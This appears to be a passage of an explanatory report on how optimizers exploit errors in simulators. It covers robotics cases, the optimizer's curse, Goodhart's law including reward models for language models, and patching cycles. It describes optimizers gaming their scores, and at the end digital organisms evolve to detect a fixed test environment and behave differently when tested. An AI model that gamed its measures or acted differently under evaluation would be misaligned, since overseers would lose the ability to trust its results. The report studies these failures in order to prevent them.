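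A test on real hardware can still differ from real use. Gongora, Passow and Hopgood (2009), in *Robustness analysis of evolutionary controller tuning using real systems*, evolved altitude and heading controllers on a small indoor helicopter. To prevent crashes while tuning the altitude controller, they fixed the helicopter to a light stand that let it rise to 1.4 meters but not turn or tilt. Springs canceled the stand's weight, but the stand's mass still slowed the helicopter's response. The evolved controller compensated with a strong integral term, which adds up past errors and pushes harder the longer they last.

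The altitude became unstable in free flight, without the extra mass, and stabilized once Gongora and colleagues removed the integral term. They had tuned the heading controller on a turntable, which changed the helicopter's motion less, and it worked reliably in free flight apart from a constant offset. The stand was in effect a physical simulator of free flight with an error in its inertia, and the altitude controller depended on that error.

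Thompson's circuit suggests that a controller tuned in free flight could still depend on one particular motor or room, although Gongora and colleagues think it safe to assume that the gap would disappear if they could use the unrestrained helicopter. They did find one advantage in real tests. The helicopter never behaved exactly the same way twice, so when they carried the best controller of each generation into the next and retested it, its score changed. Controllers that had scored well by luck tended to lose their place, and the population became more consistent although the score did not reward consistency. A simulator without random variation repeats its errors exactly, so a candidate that exploits one keeps its high score however often engineers test it.

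### Are the remaining exploits harder to notice?

Repairs are likely to leave subtler exploits. Engineers repair the exploits they notice, so the ones that remain tend to be ones they missed. Smaller errors also tend to produce less suspicious scores. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect results almost at once. Feldt had expected a hard problem, so he became suspicious of the simulator. A large enough braking force was overflowing the computer's number format, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. An error that improved the score by 5% would probably not have led him to investigate.

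However, an obscure error can still produce an obvious exploit. Lehman and colleagues also report that an evolutionary algorithm found a bug in the decades-old Atari game Q*bert. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it. But the exploit was easy to notice because it raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

The direct evidence that remaining exploits are subtler is mostly anecdotal. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student's evolved soft robot whose scores rose and leveled off just as they would in a successful run, until a video showed the robot flying away by using a physics bug. The post warns that similar exploits could go unnoticed in problems that are harder to visualize. That is plausible, but this example doesn't show it, because the exploit was obvious on video. Mouret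 and Chatzilygeroudis, by contrast, say that many cheating behaviors are easy to dismiss, such as robots that explode and travel at high speed, or that jump impossibly high.

Published cases cannot show how common subtle exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a collection of "greatest hits", which favors entertaining exploits that somebody understood. Research papers often leave exploits out. For example, the 2013 paper by Cheney and colleagues mentions neither the vibrating robots nor the patches. It does describe a gait called the Jitter, in which a robot moves forward by bouncing its rear up and down. The gait may be legitimate, or it may gain a little from remaining errors in the simulated floor, and we can't tell which from simulated distances alone.

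The robot arm that Jin and colleagues trained to hit a block with a hammer is a better candidate for a hidden exploit, because it succeeded far more often in simulation than in reality. But the cause of that gap is unclear, so it does not show that better physics made exploits harder to notice. To test that, researchers would have to run the same search in several versions of a simulator, from crude to accurate, and ask engineers to pick out the exploits without knowing which version produced each design. They would also have to test the designs on real hardware, because otherwise they could not count the exploits that the engineers missed.

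## The case for simulating less

Every simulator has errors, and an engineer can try to make them useless to the optimizer instead of repairing them. Nick Jakobi, who developed this idea at the University of Sussex, pointed out in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) that a simulator has to be accurate only in the respects that a controller relies on. If a robot's only sensor is sonar, for example, the colors of the walls don't matter. A designer could therefore simulate very little, as long as something stops the controllers from relying on the rest.

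Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the real robot did its task reliably. He did not compare real scores with simulated ones, so his results do not measure how much the simulator overestimated the designs' performance.

### How a minimal simulation works

The designer first lists the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands and how a distance sensor responds to a wall. Jakobi calls these the base set, and the designer models them, often crudely. The simulator must also return some value for everything it doesn't model, and controllers could come to depend on those made-up values. The designer therefore changes them at random from one trial to the next, so much that no controller that relies on them can score well consistently. The designer also varies the base set, but only by about as much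 as the model is likely to be wrong.

The procedure is meant to produce controllers that meet two conditions, which Jakobi considers sufficient for transfer. A controller must depend only on the base set ("base set exclusive"), and it must tolerate the differences between the modeled base set and the real one ("base set robust").

Randomization works by lowering an exploit's average score. Suppose an honest controller scores 10 in every trial, while an exploit scores 14 when a made-up value suits it and 2 when it doesn't. If the value suits the exploit in a fraction p of trials, its average is 2 + 12p, so it beats the honest controller only if p is above two-thirds. Randomization protects less well if an exploit can score very high in a single trial. An exploit that scores 100 in one trial out of ten and 2 in the others still beats the honest controller, with an average of 11.8. A cap on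 the score would prevent this.

The variation has to occur between trials and not just within them. Suppose a light sensor facing a black wall should return something between 0 and 13. A controller can rely on the 7 if the simulator always returns 7, or on those constant changes if the simulator draws a new random number at every moment. Jakobi's solution is to use a different rule to generate the values in each trial, so that only the range stays constant.

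Domain randomization is the current term for varying a simulator's parameters during training so that a solution cannot depend on one setting. It most resembles Jakobi's variation of the base set, since parameters such as mass and friction usually stay near plausible values. It can improve the real robot's performance without reducing the overestimate, as it did for the robot arm that Jin and colleagues trained.

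### Jakobi's three robots

Jakobi first tried the method on the Khepera, a wheeled robot about 6 centimeters across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn toward that side at a T-junction. The junction was awkward to model, so Jakobi simulated only straight corridors. After a set distance, the program moved the robot from one corridor to the middle of another, facing the wall. In a real maze, the opening it came through would have been behind it, but the simulation had a solid wall there. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall meaningless by setting them to their maximum in some trials and to low or random values in others.

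The simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers, and it ignored momentum. Evolution needed about four hours to run trials that would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. The controller that Jakobi tested turned the right way in all 60 real trials. Twenty of these took place in a corridor 11 centimeters wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

The second robot carried a camera and had to approach a white triangle on a black wall while ignoring a white square. Researchers at Sussex had already evolved controllers for this task on the real machine, which were about 80% reliable in steady lighting but failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. Jakobi did not simulate the lamps. His program specified only that a camera pixel aimed at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one aimed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. Pixels aimed at the floor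 or ceiling could return anything. Under the flashing lamps, the real robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials.

The comparison with the earlier controllers is not entirely fair, because Jakobi also changed the type of neural network. Over repeated runs in the new simulator, the original type never produced a reliable controller, apparently because there was too much variation for it. Jakobi had expected this kind of problem. A cruder simulator needs more random variation to be safe, but with too much variation the search finds no controller that works.

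The third robot had eight legs and sixteen motors. Predicting what happens when its legs collide or its belly drags would have taken a great deal of measurement. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a simulator that was accurate only for successful walking. It computed the speed of each side of the robot by multiplying the distance each leg swept backward by a weight, from 0 for a fully raised leg to 1 for a leg on the ground, and adding the results. This is wrong for a half-raised leg, which pushes against nothing.

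Suppose two legs on one side sweep backward by 0.1 with a weight of 0.8, while the other two swing forward by 0.1 with a weight of 0.2. The total is 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.12. The best possible total is 0.2, which requires the pushing legs to be on the ground and the returning legs to be fully raised. A real robot should walk the same way, and the formula is about right for that gait. Jakobi subtracted points for tipping over or dragging the belly. The simulator was badly wrong about clumsy walkers, but they scored less than good ones, so exploiting the error brought no advantage.

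This simulator needed no random variation. Jakobi reports that the real robot walked, turned away from obstacles and backed off when it bumped into something, but he gives no measurements because the robot had no sensors on its legs. He also warns that the approach may not help when the designer can't tell in advance what successful motion will look like. That would rule out much of the work on evolved creatures, since Sims and Cheney wanted evolution to discover the gaits.

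### How much noise to add

An optimizer can also exploit a simulator's noise. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this with a more detailed simulator of the Khepera robot, using equations they had fitted to measurements of the real one. They evolved controllers to avoid obstacles or to approach a lamp, with no noise, the noise level measured on the robot, or twice that level. They ran each combination of task and noise level five times, then rated how closely the real behavior matched the simulated behavior, on a scale up to 10.

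| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and the samples are small, but individual failures make the pattern believable. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by turning exactly 90 degrees every time. The real robot never turned by the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path and hit things because it was blind on one side. A controller evolved with double noise drove forward only when random jumps raised the readings of two light sensors at the same time. These jumps were too small on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side and hardly approached the lamp.

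Jakobi later attributed the failures with extra noise to the noise being equally strong in every trial, which let controllers rely on it. He recommended realistic noise for the features a controller must use (the base set), with the level varying somewhat between trials. Other features can vary without regard for realism.

### Choosing what to randomize

Mouret and colleagues object that there is no general method for deciding what to randomize or by how much. Jakobi's partial answer on the amount is that people who build a simulator usually have some idea of how inaccurate it is, and can use that estimate to set the range of variation. But he also calls his guidelines very general and says they don't guarantee success.

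Knowing what to randomize is harder. Jakobi concedes that a simulator's accidental features can be hard to spot, and a designer can't deliberately randomize a feature that nobody has noticed. Varying the known features may not help either. For example, RoboTwin's false collision between can and basket occurred in nearly every resting pose, so it would still have occurred reliably if the can's position had changed in every trial.

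### Navigation without physics

In a much larger experiment, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (*Rethinking Sim2Real*, 2022) left out most of the physics instead of randomizing it. They used reinforcement learning to train four-legged robots to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building, guided by a depth camera and an estimate of their own position. The study covered three robots (the A1, the AlienGo and the larger Spot) and two simulators, Habitat and iGibson.

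In every version, the policy set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds once per second. In kinematic training, the simulator moved the robot directly to the position these speeds implied, or left it in place if the move would have caused a collision. In dynamic training, a leg controller converted the speeds into joint torques 240 times per second, and a physics engine computed the contact between feet and floor. Each policy trained for three days on eight graphics processors, and training all of them took 6,912 GPU-hours.

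Truong and colleagues then tested the policies on 1,100 simulated routes. Policies trained kinematically did better overall, even when tested with the full physics, which had not been part of their training. For the A1 in iGibson, the success rate was 62.1% after kinematic training and 24.2% after dynamic training. Dynamic policies also did badly when moved to a different simulator. Those trained for the A1 in Habitat succeeded on 49.8% of routes there but only 22.3% in iGibson. Both simulators use the Bullet physics engine, so these policies must have depended on something more incidental than the choice of engine.

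In the first of these comparisons, the main tests used a better leg controller than dynamic training did, because the better one was too slow to train with. When Truong and colleagues retested the policies with the controller from dynamic training, kinematic training still did better in every case except the A1 trained in iGibson, which is the case behind the 62.1% and 24.2%. The general result is therefore better supported than those two figures.

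Truong and colleagues give two explanations for the advantage, and only the first concerns errors in physics. They argue that the dynamic policies overfitted to details of the simulated legs that did not hold elsewhere, and the fall from 49.8% to 22.3% supports this. The second explanation is that the kinematic policies got more practice because their simulation runs much faster. A kinematic policy could practice for 500 million steps in three days, while a dynamic policy got only 50 million in seven. After those training times, the kinematic policy for the A1 led by 12 percentage points in a test with full physics.

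Experience alone could produce that lead even if the physics were perfect. Comparing the two kinds of policy after the same number of steps would isolate the effect of physics errors.

Kinematically trained policies also did better in tests on a real Spot in an office lobby. Each kind of policy made 15 runs, and the simulated tests used a scan of the same lobby.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot |
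|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 60% | 40% |
| iGibson, dynamic | 20% | about 67% |
| Habitat, kinematic | 93% | 100% |

The dynamic policies from Habitat came too close to an obstacle about 41 times per run on average, compared with 3 times for the kinematic ones. However, only one row of the table shows an overestimate. The iGibson policies did far better in reality than in simulation, so errors in their favor can't explain their simulated scores. Truong and colleagues note that dynamic policies tended to choose low speeds, because the simulated legs could become unstable at high speeds while the real ones did not. Such an error makes a policy too cautious, which is a drawback of inaccurate physics but not an exploit.

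Kinematic training could leave out the legs because Spot came with a leg controller from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, that already worked on real hardware. The policy sent the controller a speed, and the controller handled balance, footsteps and joint torques. Truong and colleagues say that tasks without such a controller, including low-level walking and dexterous handling of objects, still need high-fidelity simulators.

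They also made the simple simulator more accurate in one respect. They recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds, then added random errors of the same size during training. Success on the real robot stayed at 100%, and a measure of how direct its paths were rose from about 83% to 88–89%.

### Leaving the details to a feedback controller

The same approach works for flying robots. Scheper and de Croon (2017), in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved neural networks that steered three small quadrotor drones into a triangle with unequal sides. One network set rotor speeds directly, while the other set only a velocity, which a conventional flight controller then carried out. They call the second method abstraction because the network gives simpler commands than the motors need.

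In simulation, the two networks formed the triangle without a collision in 79% and 84% of test runs. On the real drones, the network that set rotor speeds lost stability almost at once. The other flew successfully, with an average error of 3.4 centimeters in the triangle's sides. When evolving this second network, the simulator could also take steps of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.01, and the search finished in 30 minutes instead of 18 hours.

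A feedback controller makes errors in the simulated motors matter less because it measures the result and corrects it. Suppose a command u produces a speed of k × u, where the simulator assumes k = 1 but the real value is 0.8. Without feedback, the drone flies 20% too slowly. A simple feedback controller measures the speed v and sets u to 9 × (target − v). The speed then settles at

v = 9k/(1 + 9k) × target

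The final speed is 90.0% of the target for k = 1 and 87.8% for k = 0.8, so the 20% error in k changes it by only about 2.4%.

When given velocity commands, the real drones overshot and oscillated in ways the simulator had not predicted, partly because air from one drone's rotors disturbed the others. Scheper and de Croon added similar oscillations to the simulator and tested the same network. The network still succeeded in at least 85% of runs, except when the drones' response to commands was both very slow and poorly damped, in which case it failed every time.

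They could not easily find out why the rotor-level network failed, so the failure can't be counted as a known exploit. It does support the objection about what to randomize, because they had varied the main constants of the simulated drones by up to 5% during evolution and the network still failed. They also leave open how a designer should choose the level of abstraction. A poor choice can keep the search from finding a better solution. Jakobi acknowledges a similar loss in minimal simulations, where evolution can't use any real effect that the designer left out.

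### Accuracy in fewer places

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) measured which parts of a simulator are worth making more accurate. Their policy controlled two thrusters to steer a small boat over floating waste. They tested it under 14 conditions, each with 15 targets, in a second simulator and then on the water.

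One error mattered much more than the others. A microcontroller on the boat limits how quickly the thrust can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. When Batista and colleagues left this limit out of training, the success rate on the water fell from 100% to 73%. The boat swung from side to side and used almost twice as much energy. By contrast, shifting the target's position in the camera image by up to 50 pixels left the success rate at 100%.

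The policy that failed had trained with the same domain randomization as the one that succeeded, including random changes to thruster strength, the boat's balance and the forces of wind and current. The randomization did not make up for the missing limit. Batista and colleagues had to find the limit by probing the electrical signals to the motors and then add it to the simulator.

They recommend increasing fidelity where the policy is most sensitive to it and randomizing mildly elsewhere. This partly answers the objection of Mouret and colleagues, because engineers can introduce one error at a time and see how much it hurts performance. But engineers must rank the errors again for each task, as Batista and colleagues warn, and they can rank only errors that someone has already thought of.

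Most of this evidence is compatible with the case for better simulation. The eight-legged robot needed a model that was accurate about good walking, Truong and colleagues improved their results with measurements of the real Spot, and the boat needed an accurate model of its thrusters. In each case, the model had to be accurate about the features a successful controller would use. Advocates of better simulation could accept that, and Truong and colleagues agree with them about tasks in which contact forces are the main difficulty.

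The two positions still lead to different advice about the rest of the simulator. A sound general method, such as semi-implicit Euler integration, can remove exploits that no one has noticed, whereas a designer has to identify a feature before randomizing it. But each added piece of physics brings parameters to measure and code that may contain faults. Leaving out a contact model, for example, rules out any exploit that depends on one.

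## Why optimizers end up where the simulator was never checked

Engineers usually check a simulator on designs they already have. An optimizer can choose a design very different from those, so the checks may be a poor guide to the simulator's accuracy on that design. Mouret and colleagues showed how this happens by testing thousands of gaits both on a four-legged robot and in a simulation of it.

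### A map of one robot's gaits

The robot had two motors in each leg, and every motor swung back and forth once a second. Two numbers between 0 and 1 determined the gait. One set the angle around which the joints swung, and the other set how far they swung. The score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

Mouret and colleagues first ran ten trials in which they evolved gaits in the simulator and tested the winner on the robot. The winners averaged 1,294 millimeters in simulation and 411 in reality, so the simulator overestimated the distance by 883 millimeters, or about two-thirds of the simulated score. The real distances varied much more than the simulated ones, with a standard deviation of 425 millimeters against 55. Some winners must have walked far better than others, although the simulator scored them almost equally.

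With only two numbers to vary, Mouret and colleagues could then map the whole search space. They ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. Both maps had a large area of poor gaits, but the simulated map had four main peaks and the real one seemed to have only one. The high-scoring areas overlapped only in a small zone on a single peak. In one corner of the map, gaits that did very well in the simulator did very badly on the robot.

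The simulator worked well inside the zone of overlap. Many gaits there covered more than 900 millimeters in both simulation and reality, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and looked much the same in both. An engineer who checked the simulator only on gaits like these would have had good reason to trust it.

The best distance was about 1,500 millimeters on both maps, so the simulator was roughly right about how far the robot could walk, but it also gave high scores to ways of walking that didn't work. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* calls it "sim-to-real optimality" when the best policy in the simulator is also the best in reality. The quadruped's simulator fell well short of that.

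Mouret and colleagues blame two common weaknesses in simulations of legged robots. Contact models are too crude to predict in detail how a foot slips, so any gait that depends on slipping will differ on the real robot. Simulators also have trouble with dynamic gaits because the robot is often off balance, and small errors then grow quickly.

A robot balancing on one foot tips like a falling pole, so a small error in its position grows quickly. If its weight is 10 centimeters above the foot, the error grows about sixfold in a quarter of a second and about seventyfold in half a second. With three feet planted on the floor, the same error would hardly grow.

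Fast gaits are more likely to slip and be off balance, so a search for speed leads toward the motions the simulator predicts worst. Mouret and colleagues say that the best solutions in simulation are often highly dynamic and rely heavily on unrealistic effects.

### How much of a high score is error

Muratore and colleagues proved that even errors that average zero inflate the winner's score. Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated the size of this effect for normal errors in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions. In one of their examples, the highest of ten estimates for equally good options is too high by 1.54 standard deviations of the error on average (reprinted in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*).

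The overestimate is smaller when some options really are better than others. With three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations. If the three differ in steps of one standard deviation, it falls to 0.54, and with steps of three, it falls to 0.07, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

In a search over many designs of differing quality, a high score is partly deserved. Suppose that the designs' real values T follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulator adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a design with simulated score m, the probability of each possible real value t is proportional to

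exp( −t²/2 − (m − t)²/(2s²) )

This is a symmetrical bell curve, so its average is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives t = (m − t)/s², and therefore

expected real value = m / (1 + s²)

The formula also holds for the winner, because the other designs' scores add no information about its real value. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) tests a correction of this kind on 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the experiments with statistically significant results, the raw estimates were too high on average, but the corrected ones were not. That test used the correct distribution of real effects, which an engineer rarely knows.

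The highest of 1,000 normal draws averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winner's average score is 3.24 × √(1 + s²). Dividing this by 1 + s² gives the winner's average real value.

| Winner of 1,000 designs | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated score | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Real value | 2.29 | 2.90 |
| Overestimate | 2.29 | 0.72 |

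Halving the error cuts the overestimate by more than two-thirds and produces a better design. The best of the 1,000 designs has a real value of 3.24 on average, and the design chosen with the more accurate simulator falls only 0.34 short of that. Under these assumptions, the advocates of better simulation are right that improving the simulator reduces exploits rather than moving them.

Muratore and colleagues also prove a weaker result in the same direction without assuming normal errors. They show that what they call simulation optimization bias never grows when the optimizer trains on more random draws of the unknown parameters.

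The formula depends on errors being independent. An error that raises every score equally can't change which design wins. Similar designs also tend to share errors, so 1,000 variations on one gait offer fewer chances of a lucky error than 1,000 unrelated gaits. But if a whole family of gaits benefits from the same fault in the simulated floor, the search can find that family and then improve within it.

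### One faulty design in ten thousand

Normal errors are rarely extreme, but a fault in a collision routine can cause an enormous error in a tiny fraction of designs. Suppose the simulator also adds 10 points to one design in every 10,000, regardless of the design's real value. A search of 100 designs has about a 1% chance of including such a design, since 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. A search of 100,000 includes about ten on average, and fewer than one such search in 20,000 includes none. When a search includes an affected design, one nearly always wins, because 10 points is far more than ordinary errors and differences in real value can add.

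| Designs searched | Chance of meeting the artifact | Winner's average real value, s = 1 | Winner's average real value, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Halving the typical error doesn't change the chance that a search finds the artifact. In a search of 100,000 designs, it reduces the overestimate of the winning design only from about 11.1 to 10.3. The winner in the more accurate simulator is really worth 1.3, less than a search of 100 designs would find in the cruder one. Without the artifact, the same search would have found a design worth 3.9.

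Much larger searches recover some of the loss. Among 10 million designs, about 1,000 have the artifact, and the optimizer picks a good one of these. Its real value equals that of the best-scoring design out of 1,000 in a simulator without the fault, so the artifact has made 9,999 of every 10,000 trials useless. The winner's score is still more than 10 points too high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this more generally in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They add an independent error to a true value, as above, and examine the correlation between score and true value among the candidates with the highest scores. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. With normal errors, the correlation falls toward zero, but very slowly. If the errors follow a power law,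 under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, and the true values have a thinner tail, the correlation becomes negative, so pushing the score higher makes the real result worse.

The right repair depends on which kind of error the simulator has. Finer integration and better parameters reduce the many small errors. For a rare artifact, someone has to find it and then fix it separately, for example by capping the score or correcting the faulty routine.

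### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

To look for the artifact, an engineer might build 100 random designs and compare each with its simulation, but there is a 99% chance that none of them would have it. Finding at least one with 95% probability would take about 30,000 builds. Building only the winner of a search of 100,000 designs would reveal the fault, because its simulated score would be about 12 and its real worth about 1.

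The artifact also barely changes overall measures of accuracy. With s = 0.5, it raises the typical error (the root mean square) from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowers the correlation between simulated and real values from 0.894 to 0.891. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes one such measure, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, which researchers compute from pairs of simulated and real scores for the same policies.

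The correlation can also be high over all designs but much weaker among the best. Even without the artifact, the 0.894 falls to about 0.53 within the top-scoring 1% of designs, because their scores are so similar that errors account for much of the difference between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have thicker tails than a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.99, it's risky to keep less than the top 14% of candidates, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Evolutionary searches are usually far more selective than that.

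These examples made the generous assumption that errors are independent of real value. The quadruped's simulator was accurate for one kind of good gait and inaccurate for other kinds. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on reward models for language models, describes a simple system with the same feature. Real values again have a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for designs with real values above 1 or below −1, and designs in between have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.

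The scores in this system are right on average for every type of design, and exact for the best ones, the roughly one in six with a real value above 1. Yet the winner of a search over 1,000 designs is usually mediocre, with a score a little over 6 and a real value of about 0.4. The winner's real value can exceed 1 only if it is one of the exactly scored designs, which becomes less likely as the search grows. An engineer who tested the simulator only on good designs would therefore find no error and still end up with a mediocre design.

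*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which errors tend to be larger for worse candidates, and maximizing the score drives the true value to its minimum.

### Accuracy that depends on the policy

The same problem can arise outside robotics when a new policy takes a system into unfamiliar conditions. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator of a large retailer's inventory. The simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, and predicts how much stock would have arrived and sold under a different ordering policy. One test covered about 20,000 products over a year. The retailer had randomly assigned some of them to a new policy trained by reinforcement learning and left the rest on the old one.

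Wang and colleagues compared simulated with actual quantities for each product and week by fitting a line through zero. A slope of 1 means the simulator gets the scale right, and a slope below 1 means large predictions tend to be too large. The slope was close to 1 for sales and about 0.9 for inventory, but only about 0.7 for orders and 0.67 for arriving stock. The predictions were weakest for the quantities that the policy controlled most directly. This may be because the simulator left out practical constraints that changed some orders before the retailer placed them.

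They then simulated the new policy for every product, including those that had stayed on the old one. The simulation matched reality better for products that had actually used the new policy. Wang and colleagues conclude that measured accuracy depends on the policy, so engineers should check a simulator under the policy they intend to use.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it may appear because, for products on the old policy, it compares the new policy's simulated results with the old policy's real results, which would differ even if the simulator were perfect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not isolate the cause of the remaining difference. A cleaner test would simulate each product under the policy it actually used, then compare the two groups' errors.

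They also trained one forecasting model on simulated data from a new policy and another on real data from earlier policies, then used both to predict how much stock would arrive under the new policy. In the second of two deployments, the model trained on simulated data had errors of 9% to 15%, compared with 25% to 28% for the one trained on real data, even though the simulation was imperfect. This supports using simulators, but it also suggests that past measurements may be a poor basis for judging how a new policy will behave. The study did not test for exploits, since the models only had to predict arrivals.

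### Keeping the search where the simulator works

A direct remedy is to keep the search inside the simulator's validated regime, the range of designs and motions in which someone has compared it with measurements. Limits on the design alone may not be enough. Every gait on the quadruped's map was defined by the same two parameters, each between 0 and 1, but the accuracy of the predictions depended on how the robot moved. An engineer would need to reject gaits in which the feet slip or the body spends too long off balance.

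Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used a version of this remedy in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a neural network in a simulator to control TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds a very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The network set the voltages of all 19 of TCV's magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

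Degrave and colleagues knew of conditions in which their simulator predicted the plasma poorly. They lowered the network's reward when the plasma approached some of these conditions and ended the simulation, with a large penalty, when it entered others. They call this "learned-region avoidance". A policy that exploited the simulator's errors there would have lost more from the penalty than it gained.

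Degrave and colleagues treated a hardware fault in the same way. The power supply could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction and the network commanded too little voltage. They penalized currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

The network then ran on the real tokamak without further training. In the basic test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimeters in its shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters. But Degrave and colleagues also modelled delays and noise in the sensors and power supplies, and varied the plasma's properties over ranges taken from earlier experiments, so we can't tell from this result how much the avoidance contributed.

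They also warn that the controller is not guaranteed to prevent disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly becomes unstable, and recommend a separate safety system for any tokamak that can't tolerate them. They caution that giving their own controller a more powerful network with memory might make it too specialized to the simulator's behavior.

A less rigid alternative is to discount each score by the error expected for that kind of design. In the selection formula, s can differ between designs. Suppose a slipping gait scores 5 with s = 2, while a steady one scores 3 with s = 0.5. Their expected real values are 5/5 = 1 and 3/1.25 = 2.4, so the steady gait is the better choice. The difficulty with such corrections, as Ben-Haim notes, is where to get the probabilities. Mouret and colleagues estimate the simulator's accuracy for different gaits from a small number of real trials.

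### What the limits give up

Restricting the search can exclude the best designs along with the exploits. Mouret and colleagues expect that the best real behaviors will often be highly tuned, which a simulator is likely to predict badly. On their quadruped, a search confined to the zone where the two maps agreed could have found gaits that covered more than 900 millimeters in reality, over twice the 411 that the unrestricted search achieved. But the best real gait covered about 1,500, and a cautious limit on slipping or balance might have ruled it out.

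Limits on a design's parameters don't protect against simulator errors inside those limits. A rare artifact can occur among ordinary designs. An optimizer also tends to move toward its limits, so it often ends up with combinations of extreme values that nobody has measured together. If a design has ten adjustable parameters, about 65% of the possible designs have at least one parameter in the outermost tenth of its range. If engineers test one parameter at a time and keep the rest near the middle, they leave most of those designs unchecked.

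Degrave and colleagues limited these losses by excluding only the conditions they knew the simulator handled badly, rather than confining the search to plasmas measured in earlier experiments. They point out that little or no past data exists for new plasma shapes, whereas a simulator can calculate their behavior directly. In one experiment, their controller held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for the full 200 milliseconds planned. They had trained it in a simplified simulation that treated the plasma as having no pressure.

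A rule that allowed only measured conditions would probably have prevented that experiment. Its success is evidence for better simulation, because equations that describe the forces correctly can hold well outside the conditions where they were tested. But excluding only known problems does not protect against undiscovered errors.

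## Whether repeated patching runs out of exploits

If a simulator has a finite number of exploitable errors and every patch permanently removes one, the cycle of searching and patching must eventually end. But patches can also introduce new errors. Suppose a simulator starts with 10 exploitable errors, and each patch removes one but adds half an error on average. Removing them all takes about 20 patches, because the first 10 patches add 5 errors, the next 5 add 2.5, and so on. If each patch adds one error on average, the expected number of patches is infinite.

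Time matters too. A search tends to find the common, profitable errors first, so the remaining ones may take much longer to appear.

### Carbon atoms in one place

Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. They scored each arrangement with a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The best-scoring arrangement put every atom at the same point.

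A model can make this mistake if it adds up an energy for each pair of atoms and is wrong at very short distances. A buckyball of 60 atoms has 90 bonds, but its atoms make 1,770 pairs. If the model assigned each pair at zero distance a tenth of the energy reduction of a proper bond, 60 atoms piled at one point would have almost twice the total energy reduction of the buckyball's bonds.

The physicists patched the model to prevent atoms from occupying the same point. The next search again found arrangements with very low energy, but these violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

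This is the clearest reported case of exploits moving after a patch, although it lasted only two rounds. Without the energies, we can't tell whether the second exploit inflated the score as much as the first. The search ended because the physicists gave up, so we don't know whether the errors would eventually have run out. A broader patch might have done better. For example, a repulsion that grows without limit as atoms approach each other would penalize near-overlaps as well as exact ones.

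### Organisms that passed the test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without this advantage complicating the results. He had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

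The test environment in effect simulated the normal one. Replication rates stayed level at first but then rose. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly in the normal environment.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could benefit afterward.

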